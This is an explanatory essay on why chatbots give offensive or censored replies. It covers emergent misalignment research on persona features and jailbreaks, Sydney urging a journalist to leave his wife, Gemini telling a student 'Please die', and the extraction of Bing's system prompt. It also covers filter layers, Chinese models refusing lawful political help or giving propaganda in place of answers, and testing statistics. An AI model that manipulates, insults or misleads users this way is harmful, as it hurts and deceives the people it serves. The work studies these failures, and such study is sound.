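The malicious programmer probably also has unpleasant opinions about women and history, and a model that learns to imitate his code picks these up too. If the user asked for the security hole, a helpful programmer would be as likely to include it as a malicious one, so the odds would stay at 1 to 999. This matches the result with the security class.

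Real training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time rather than choosing between two characters. By this calculation, 6,000 examples should have made the model malicious almost always, but it gave a misaligned answer only one time in five, even on the selected questions.

Researchers have since looked for such characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many separate features, each of which tends to become active for a recognisable kind of text. The researchers looked for features that could make the original model misaligned when artificially strengthened, and feature number 10 had the largest effect.

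The pretraining text that activated feature 10 most strongly consisted of quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model break its rules, those that give the model a new character to play activated the feature most strongly. The researchers therefore called it the "toxic persona" feature. They also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour, which suggests that the model could still play the polite character.

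Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also looked for persona features in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behavior almost to normal.

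They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm. Web text therefore still matters when only the fine-tuning has changed, because it seems to be the source of the characters that fine-tuning brings out.

However, this doesn't show that deleting text featuring villains from the training data would solve the problem, because a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. Deleting that text would also remove most thrillers and many of Shakespeare's plays. The model might also become worse at recognising villainy, just as Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxicity were worse at identifying it.

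The damage is uneven, and some of the unevenness seems to exist before the harmful fine-tuning starts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded how models responded internally to test questions before that fine-tuning, and could partly predict from this which answers would turn out badly afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, hoping a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but none clearly achieved this.

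Fine-tuning a model on profanity can also change more than its language. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a forum post, first reproduced the insecure-code result on two open models and then fine-tuned on profanity. This also caused misalignment, but of a different kind. The post is informal work by one person, so it is weaker evidence than the larger studies. Still, a company might well fine-tune a chatbot to swear a little, to make it sound more natural, without expecting any effect on its opinions.

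No company has publicly traced a chatbot scandal to emergent misalignment. It also doesn't fit Grok's two incidents very well, since both began suddenly and ended within a day. But a developer who fine-tunes a model to be "politically incorrect" has some reason to worry about what else the model will learn. A toxicity filter on the fine-tuning data wouldn't remove that risk, because such a filter would have passed all 6,000 of Betley's code examples.

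### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to a limited group of users of its search engine Bing. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. In other conversations, it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. When he disagreed, it told him he had not been a good user.

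These replies were more manipulative and insulting than hateful, and few contained a word that a blocklist would catch. Microsoft's explanation, given on 15 February before Roose's article appeared, was that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions, which led to a style Microsoft had not intended.

Length might matter because the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text the model reads as the conversation grows. If the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and each exchange adds 300, the prompt makes up 40% of the text after five exchanges but only about 6% after 50. Most of the rest is the conversation, including the chatbot's earlier replies. If one reply is a little too emotional, the next one continues from it. A model doesn't give every token equal weight, so these shares are only a rough guide to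 influence.

Microsoft limited conversations to five questions on 17 February, and reports of such replies soon became much rarer. That fits Microsoft's explanation, although the company may have changed other things at the same time. Three years later, Tencent gave a similar explanation for Yuanbao's obscenity.

The instructions may have contributed too. A student got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which required its replies to be "interesting, entertaining and engaging", much like the line that xAI blamed in 2025. But many chatbots have had such instructions without producing declarations of love to journalists. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. ChatGPT began offering GPT-4 in March 2023 without a similar scandal, so the cause was probably the fine-tuning, the instructions or the conversations, rather than GPT-4's training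 text alone.

Developers now try to train models not to drift in this way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the text a model receives by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer of the product and then the user. The model's earlier messages have no authority and should not affect how it interprets higher-ranking rules.

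### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

People noticed a far milder change of style in August 2026. Graham Barlow, an editor at TechRadar, was discussing the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen* with ChatGPT when it used the f-word to describe a character's actions. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Barlow calls this completely unprompted, although he had written "God damn" earlier in the conversation. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he found two discussions of it on Reddit.

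Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* summarises other examples that Business Insider collected. ChatGPT put an expletive next to the quantity of sliced green onions in a recipe, and swore about a GitHub outage. It also suggested "big ass kolaches" (kolaches are a kind of pastry) to Alexis Boger, who uses the chatbot for work and recipes. Boger thought it was copying her style.

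Barlow guessed that OpenAI had changed the rules. The company had updated its Model Spec that week, and he found that swearing was off by default but only as a "guideline", the lowest level of instruction. The model can override a guideline when the context hints that it should. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which is enough reason for it to swear.

The pirate example, though, was already in the version that OpenAI (2025) published in February of that year, 18 months before people noticed the swearing, so it can't explain the new habit by itself. The October 2025 version also allowed profanity only in "clearly appropriate contexts", such as rap lyrics for which the user has asked for it, and a recipe with onions doesn't fit that description. By default, the model should sound like a colleague and give answers polite enough to show to a teacher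 or doctor.

However, the same document allows the model to match a casual tone. If a user writes "yooooooooo", OpenAI prefers "Yo! What's up?" to a formal greeting. A model that takes this too far could end up swearing at someone who has written "God damn". OpenAI also warns that its models don't yet fully follow the document, so the model may have sworn because it applied a rule too eagerly or because it broke one.

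A change of model is a more likely explanation. On 6 August, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free ChatGPT users (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026), and Business Insider noted that the swearing had increased at roughly the same time. But the evidence is thin, because nobody published a count of swearwords before and after the change, and once a few people had posted screenshots, others probably started looking for examples. OpenAI declined to comment, so it isn't known whether the company meant ChatGPT to swear more.

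In November 2026 the testing firm Vals reported how often 102 models used the f-word and a few milder outbursts, according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026). Of these, 88 never did. Models trained after July 2026 swore more than older ones, but almost entirely in their reasoning, the working text a model writes before its final answer. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in more than 8% of transcripts.

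Attempts that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. Connor Frank, who wrote the report, isn't certain of the cause, but he suspects that developers now train models on harder tasks, and that models which get stuck reproduce the language of frustrated people on the web. The final answers in these tests were mostly clean, so the cause, whatever it is, doesn't directly explain a swearword in a recipe.

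People disagreed about whether ChatGPT's swearing was a fault. Barlow liked it, and an Australian user told Business Insider that it made conversations feel much more natural. OpenAI has since moved away from detailed rules on such matters. It reorganised its Model Spec around five values so that models could use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the style rules.

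### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can find out whether an instruction or a model caused a reply by holding one fixed and changing the other. Suppose a company tests two models with two system prompts, one plain and one with an instruction to give edgy replies. It sends all four combinations the same 1,000 messages and counts the offensive answers.

| | Plain prompt | Edgy prompt |
|---|---|---|
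| Model A | 1 | 40 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 |

If the company has only model A, it will see offensive replies rise from 1 to 40 when it adds the edgy prompt, and will blame the prompt. If it always uses the edgy prompt, it will see them fall from 40 to 2 when it switches to model B, and will blame model A. Both conclusions are correct but incomplete, because the high count occurs only when model A is used with the edgy prompt. That prompt adds 39 offensive replies with model A but only one with model B, and the two models produce the same number with the plain prompt.

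xAI seems to have run only the first comparison. It kept Grok's model, removed instructions and found that the bad replies depended on three lines. That supports its claim about the lines, though it didn't publish the test messages or the counts. To support its claim that the model wasn't to blame, it would also have to try the same lines on other models, including an earlier version of Grok. And because the lines told Grok to reflect the tone of a thread, xAI should repeat the test with the hateful posts taken out. If Grok still volunteered remarks about Jewish surnames, Johnston would be right that it wasn't just echoing its users.

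The useful comparison for ChatGPT's swearing is between models given the same system prompt. OpenAI could replay the same conversations to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna and count the swearwords in their replies. Outsiders can do this only if both models remain available and any hidden instructions are the same for both.

If Luna swore more, the cause would be the model, but the test wouldn't show whether the extra swearing came from pretraining or fine-tuning. To find out, OpenAI would have to fine-tune the same pretrained model in two different ways, much as Betley and colleagues did when they trained copies of GPT-4o on different sets of code.

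## Refusals and filters at the moment of reply

A developer who can't find every unwelcome sentence in the training text can still try to stop the chatbot from sending one. Most large chatbots use several layers of protection. Much of the public evidence about these layers comes from Chinese chatbots, because people know roughly which subjects the government forbids and some Chinese companies let anyone download their models.

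### Between the question and the answer

A company can block a question before the chatbot's model reads it. When a user asks a Chinese chatbot about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate whom BabyQ also avoided discussing, a blocklist or classifier can check the message first. If it finds something forbidden, the chatbot sends a scripted deflection or an error message. The model never runs in that case, so the check stops harmless answers as easily as dangerous ones.

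If the message passes the filter, the model may still reply with an apology or an approved statement that it learned in fine-tuning. Nobody has written an exact rule for when to do so, so the model may refuse one wording of a question and answer another.

An output filter can check the finished answer together with the question, which it must do to catch a reply like BabyQ's "No". But the user then has to wait for the whole answer. Many chatbots therefore show each word as the model produces it and check the text as it grows. If the filter finds a problem halfway through, the chatbot deletes words that the user has already read.

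According to Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, DeepSeek's chatbot was asked to list China's Nobel laureates and had named several scientists when it reached the letters "Liu". The entire answer then vanished. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by suggesting a change of topic and a new conversation, after which the old conversation disappeared from the user's history.

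### Telling the layers apart

An outsider sees only the screen, but each layer tends to leave its own signs.

| Layer | Typical sign | In a copy on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the question | The same message or error, almost at once | Gone |
| Refusal learned in fine-tuning | An apology or approved statement, which may depend on the wording of the question | Still there |
| Check on the finished answer | A fixed message after about as long as a normal answer takes | Gone |
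| Deletion after display | Part of an answer appears and then vanishes | Gone |

The only unmistakable sign of a separate filter is a reply being deleted after it appears. Uniform wording pointed to a rule in BabyQ's case, but it is weaker evidence with a current chatbot because a model can learn to repeat one refusal word for word. Timing is also unreliable because it depends on how busy the company's computers are.

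The best way to find out what causes a refusal is to compare the app with a downloaded copy of the same version of the model, which comes without the company's filters or system prompt. If the app refuses a question and the copy answers it, the filters or the prompt are responsible. If both refuse, the model has probably learned to refuse. The tester has to ask each question many times because replies are partly random.

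DeepSeek published its R1 model for anyone to run, so researchers can test it without the app's filters. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 censors political answers even on a private computer, so at least part of the censorship is in the model itself. Local tests can't measure how much the app's filters add.

Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes first and gave a standard statement favourable to China, so an audit that counted only apologies would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

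The researchers kept only questions that R1 had censored, so the collection can't show how often it censors. To measure that, they tested it on 30 new questions about each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, but only two thirds of the questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign to industrialise China.

The researchers also put the original 10,030 questions to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, which censored about 13% of them. R1 and V3 started from the same pretrained model, so differences in pretraining text can't explain the gap. Later training probably explains it, although the gap is exaggerated because the questions were chosen for R1's failures. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored 0.3% or less.

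Very little training can produce this behaviour. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores on maths and science tests stayed about the same. It also began to censor answers on other sensitive subjects.

DeepSeek's online service seems to add a filter of its own. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used the service to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles that China had censored. Four questions produced the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank reply. In another 72 cases, the model's visible reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none.

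That measure is crude, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words. Still, none of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China had the same result. It isn't clear whether the model had learned to drop the subject in the 72 unusual answers or a filter replaced what it wrote. The local R1 usually skipped its reasoning when it censored, which is slight evidence for a filter, but Naseh and colleagues collected their questions in English.

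### What a filter costs

Suppose a chatbot produces a million replies, of which 1,000 are offensive. Its output filter catches 95% of the offensive ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter stops 950 offensive replies and lets 50 through. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless replies, so only about 9% of the replies it blocks are offensive.

This happens because offensive replies are rare. If p is the share of replies that are offensive, c the share of those that the filter catches, and w the share of harmless replies that it wrongly blocks, then

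share of blocked replies that are offensive = cp / (cp + w(1 − p))

If offensive replies were ten times as common, 49% of the replies the same filter blocked would be offensive. A filter can therefore score very well on a test set that is half abuse and still annoy many polite users after launch.

The company can make the filter stricter or more lenient by moving its threshold. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two show invented but plausible settings.

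| Offensive replies caught | Harmless replies blocked | Offensive, let through | Harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 |
| 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| 99% | 3% | 10 | 29,970 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strictest one stops 40 more offensive replies but blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 harmless replies for each offensive one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the offensive replies contain, since most people would accept it to stop instructions for a bomb but not to stop a mild swearword.

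Adding a second filter has a similar drawback. If two filters of the middle kind made their mistakes independently, only two or three offensive replies would get past both, but together they would block nearly 20,000 harmless ones. In practice, developers often train filters on similar examples, so the second will miss many of the same replies as the first.

The wrongly blocked replies also tend to affect the same people. If all 9,990 concerned a subject that makes up 2% of harmless conversation, the chatbot would block half of its harmless replies on that subject, while the company's overall rate of wrongly blocked replies would still be 1%.

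### Zo's two kinds of mistake

Microsoft launched Zo in December 2016, nine months after Tay, and closed it in 2019. It had the persona of a teenage girl and avoided politics and religion. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* draws on a reporter's on-and-off chats with Zo over more than a year.

When the reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she added "for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Because the two messages differ by only three words, the pair of replies is much better evidence of a topic filter than a single strange reply would be.

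Zo also responded negatively when the reporter told it that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah", but it readily discussed going to church on Sunday. If she kept mentioning a forbidden subject, it left the conversation. Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft about this, Zo became somewhat more tolerant of the words "Jews" and "Arabs", though it still eventually left.

Blocklists are often crude. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes a public one for Twitter bots that discards a message if any part of any word matches an entry. It blocks "Pakistan" and "homogenous" because each contains a slur. Its creator knew this and was willing to lose a few such words to avoid missing abuse.

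But Zo's filtering let through hostility to the subject it was avoiding. In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message. According to Neowin's fuller account of the exchange, the reporter mentioned the politician Sarah Palin, and Zo said that it didn't discuss politics. The reporter then asked about healthcare, and Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent."

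The question contained no religious word, so a check on the user's message would not have flagged it. A check on the reply should have flagged the mention of the Quran, but a list of correctly spelled words would miss "quaran". That may be how the reply got through, though Microsoft never explained it.

The misspelling also suggests that a person originally wrote the sentence, probably in an argument about Islam. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Zo's personality came from public conversations and some private chats, and that it had seen no coordinated attack like the one on Tay. It called such replies rare and said it had acted to eliminate them, objecting that they wouldn't encourage people to keep talking to Zo.

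Microsoft could have quickly added "quaran" to a blocklist, but that would not have helped the bullied Muslim user. Removing "Muslim" from the list would have helped her, but it would also have made it easier for trolls to provoke offensive replies. To avoid both mistakes, Zo needed a filter based on the meaning of whole sentences, which was much harder to build in 2017 than it is now.

### China's rules

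China's government decides some of what a chatbot must not say. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu explain that companies must also make sure their training data is lawful, and prevent illegal output by screening it and retraining their models.

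Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Article 21 provides for penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registered 238 services in 2024.

A technical standard turns these broad rules into numbers. A national committee published an early version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February of that year. The version now in force, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a think tank in Slovakia, gives its main thresholds:

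- The company must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.
- It must test the model on 2,000 questions covering the official risk categories, and at least 90% of the responses must be acceptable. A refusal can count as acceptable.
- The model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of harmless test questions.

The 2024 version also told developers to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. A forum with ten million posts could pass with up to 500,000 illegal or harmful posts, which the developer would then have to filter out.

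These thresholds are looser than they seem. A chatbot can give unacceptable responses to 200 of the 2,000 questions and still pass. Ten thousand keywords is also not many. Turing Robot said in 2017 that it had over 100,000, and BabyQ still got into trouble. The limit on wrongful refusals is five times the rate in the example above and would allow almost 50,000 blocked replies per million. CEIAS adds that companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, so they can choose easy ones.

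The rules therefore give a nervous company good reason to refuse anything close to a forbidden subject. A politically unacceptable answer can lead the regulator to intervene, while refusing legitimate questions has few consequences until the refusals reach the 5% limit.

The regulator checked on companies during a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025, and its public report named some that had changed their systems. Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages. Qihoo 360, whose children's watch had insulted Chinese people the year before, had improved its software for blocking political and pornographic content. These are the regulator's own claims, and they include no measurements of how the chatbots' replies changed.

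### 145 questions about Chinese politics

In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics to find out how Chinese chatbots differ from foreign ones. Some questions concerned events that were censored on social media or appeared in Human Rights Watch reports. Others came from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. They asked each model the questions in random order in 100 separate conversations, though they managed fewer with Ernie Bot.

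| Model | Year tested | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five models from outside China | 2023 or 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

The five foreign models were three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2. Oddly, the one with the 2.8% rate was a version of Llama 2 known as "uncensored".

Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time, but it would miss the patriotic statements that R1 gives in place of an answer. The Chinese models generally gave shorter answers than the foreign models, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

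Some answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they omitted or changed the essential facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had the lowest rates among the Chinese models, at about 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. The difference between Chinese and foreign models is therefore much less clear for inaccuracy than for refusals.

The inaccurate answers took several forms. One Chinese model disputed the question, replying that there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another, asked about internet censorship, replied only that the government managed the internet "in accordance with the law". A third answer described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

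The invented scientist may not have been intended as censorship. If censors had removed nearly everything about Liu from the Chinese web, a model trained on what remained might have guessed from his name. Pan and Xu acknowledge that both missing training data and blocking can cause such errors.

If training data also explained the refusals, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese, where censorship has shaped the text, than in English. Every model that could be compared did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Training data may still contribute, since what a model learns in one language partly carries over to another.

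Political rules better explain the gap between Chinese and foreign models than lower ability or general caution in the Chinese models. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive questions from the set of 145, such as ones about regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss publicly. The gap was much smaller on these questions, whereas general caution should have affected both kinds.

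ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one from before the Interim Measures took effect. This would fit with the rules having caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship. They also tested the models outside the companies' apps, which may add further filters.

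Political filtering can misfire as badly as Zo's did. When the researchers asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Great Wall at Mutianyu, it refused. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao.

### Newer Chinese models

Most of the models Pan and Xu tested are now three years old. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most of them much newer. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and then changed only the names of the cities and the government. This design gives better evidence about what triggers a refusal. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused in English.

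| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models usually helped with a petition when it concerned a place outside China, so they were evidently capable of the task. Kimi, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, offered a practical plan for a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

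The American models were also more reluctant about China. Their developers may have worried about the danger to someone organising a petition there, but the experiment can't show the reason. It also can't show that Chinese law caused the larger gap.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests only to express an opinion. They refused requests to organise in support of the government more often (54%) than requests to criticise it without organising anyone (42%). This resembles earlier findings that censors on Chinese social media removed calls for collective action more readily than criticism.

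Liu and colleagues also compared the groups on requests that would be harmful anywhere, half of them political. The Chinese models seemed more likely to refuse the political ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. A simple ranking of countries by refusal rate would therefore be unreliable.

The language of a request changes how a model avoids it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23% of the political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counted only refusals would have made them look much more helpful in Chinese than they were.

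CEIAS found that answers about other countries can also turn into statements about China. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised China's commitment to peace under the Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, material about China replaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin responses.

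Even when the question was about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen's reply began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. This resembles Zo's reaction to the mention of a bar mitzvah, although fine-tuning can produce such a response in a current model without a word list.

The CEIAS figures are less reliable than those of Liu and colleagues. CEIAS asked each question once per language, used another model to score the answers, and reached the models through a service whose providers may add their own instructions. It also concluded that the topic matters and the country doesn't, which conflicts with the experiment on city names. But CEIAS mostly asked for information, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity, and models may respond differently to the two kinds of request.

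Other tests give conflicting results on whether the language of a question affects the answer. Reporters Without Borders found that DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen gave almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese, but published no rates. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found that several Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese on questions about Taiwan's status. DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one of ten in English.

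Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suggests that Chinese companies deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners, but ten questions are far too few to support this. Even if the languages differed only in DeepSeek's four extra failures, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The other gaps Ko highlights, for Kimi and an older Qwen model, were one question each. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have led the models to draw on more Taiwanese text.

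### From refusing to reframing

Users can tell that something is missing when a chatbot refuses to answer, but not when it calmly gives the official version. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can describe pictures. They showed the models politically sensitive images or asked about the subjects in words, and scored refusals separately from answers that promoted the government's account. One such answer described tanks on Beijing's main avenue in 1989 as a military parade.

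The researchers compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Refused | Gave the official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The numbers only partly fit Yang and colleagues' description of this as a move from refusal to reframing. Refusals fell by 4.4 percentage points while official framing rose by 28.2, so most of the new framing must have replaced answers that were neither refusals nor propaganda.

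Greater ability may be part of the reason. A model has to recognise a famous photograph before it can give the party's version of what it shows, and the researchers found that framing depended on recognising the subject. Newer Qwen models also wrote about four times as much, which leaves more room for a political remark. The four models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate a change in Alibaba's policy.

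Official framing is harder to identify than an apology. Three human experts often disagreed about what counted, and the model that did the main scoring found fewer than half of the cases that at least two of them identified. The true rates are therefore probably higher. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but under 5% of the reframed answers.

The chatbots that Reporters Without Borders tested showed the same range of behaviour. DeepSeek refused most often and most plainly. Qwen and Ernie gave longer answers, and Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". A user who knew nothing about Xinjiang would have learned more from a refusal, which would at least have given them a reason to look elsewhere.

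### What a refusal shows about the training data

A refusal probably means that a company has marked a subject as dangerous, on purpose or by accident, but it is poor evidence of what the model learned from its training text. In the 72 odd cases that Qiu and colleagues found, R1 wrote about the topic in its reasoning but left it out of the answer, so the omission didn't come from a lack of material. Conversely, a keyword filter can block a question about a person whose name never appeared in the training data.

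An invented answer, such as one calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, is a better sign that information was missing. Official framing is harder to interpret because it can come from state media in the pretraining text, as Waight and colleagues showed, or from a few dozen fine-tuning examples.

Some filters hide differences between chatbots more completely than others. Suppose 1,000 people ask each of two chatbots whether the mayor is honest. Without a filter, the first would insult the mayor 900 times and the second 100 times, because they learned from different text. If both refuse every question containing "mayor", no user can tell them apart. If both instead use an output filter that catches 95% of insults, 45 get through from the first chatbot and five from the second, so an auditor who asked enough questions could still find the difference.

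A filter's failures can reveal more about a chatbot's training data than its refusals do. Zo's refusals to discuss Islam revealed nothing about its source conversations, but the misspelled sentence about the Quran that got past the filter suggests that at least one person in those conversations had been arguing that the book was violent.

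## Why testing before release misses such replies

Microsoft tested Tay before putting it on Twitter. In his apology, quoted by the University of Texas teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, Peter Lee mentioned user studies with diverse groups, as well as stress tests meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". People helping a company make a chatbot pleasant have little reason to order it to repeat a white supremacist slogan. 4chan users tried this and found within a day that Tay would comply.

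Choosing better testers would have helped Microsoft, but even the right testers can miss a reply that comes up only once in a million conversations.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose a chatbot gives an offensive reply in a share p of conversations. The chance that n independent test conversations all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run is unlikely. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

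(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, titled *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that its chatbot fails in no more than three conversations in 10,000. If users have a million conversations a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the company would need three million clean tests. The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

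The rule also applies only if the tests are independent and resemble what users will do. Asking 100 questions 100 times each gives 10,000 results, but they mostly show how the chatbot handles those 100 questions. Polite testers are a worse problem. Older studies suggest that users abuse the chatbot in about one in ten conversations. If the chatbot fails in 1% of those abusive conversations, it will produce 1,000 offensive replies a day, even if it never fails with polite users.

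Some users also search for failures. If a trick works once in 1,000 tries and 100 people try it 50 times each, about five of them will succeed. They can then share the wording that worked, as Tay's attackers did.

### Insults nobody asked for

Some of the strangest failures have happened to people who weren't trying to cause them. In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. Gemini told him he was "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and ended with "Please die. Please."

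In a statement reported in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called Gemini's reply an example of the "non-sensical" responses that language models sometimes give. That word doesn't fit well, because the message was fluent and addressed to the reader. Google said the reply broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones, but it didn't say what it had changed or why Gemini's safety filters had let the reply through.

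Some people on Reddit suspected that a user had manipulated Gemini into writing the message. Reddy says he did nothing to provoke it, and Google didn't answer CBS News' questions about whether such manipulation was possible. The homework may have influenced the message, since texts about ageing often discuss burdens on families and public budgets, and the model may have applied that language to Reddy. This is only a guess, but Google could have tested it by replaying the conversation many times, with and without the passages about old age.

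In January 2026, Tencent's Yuanbao insulted a user who had made an ordinary request for help with code. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tencent checked its logs and confirmed that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply. The company also denied a popular theory that an irritated employee had typed it. An industry analyst guessed that the model had picked up the language from programmers' notes in its training data, which would fit a conversation about code, but Tencent didn't confirm this.

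Tencent's description of the reply as a "low-probability anomaly" is believable but incomplete. The Star reports that tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day. If 20 million people each got ten replies, an insult with a one-in-50-million chance per reply would still appear about four times a day. To rule out a rate that high, Tencent would have needed to run 150 million tests without seeing an insult.

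But the same user reported two insults within two hours, which would be practically impossible if every reply had the same tiny chance of being an insult. Something about those conversations must have made an insult much more likely, and engineers with the logs could have looked for it. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) mentions recordings from several users, which would also suggest a repeatable fault. Other reports, however, describe only one complainant.

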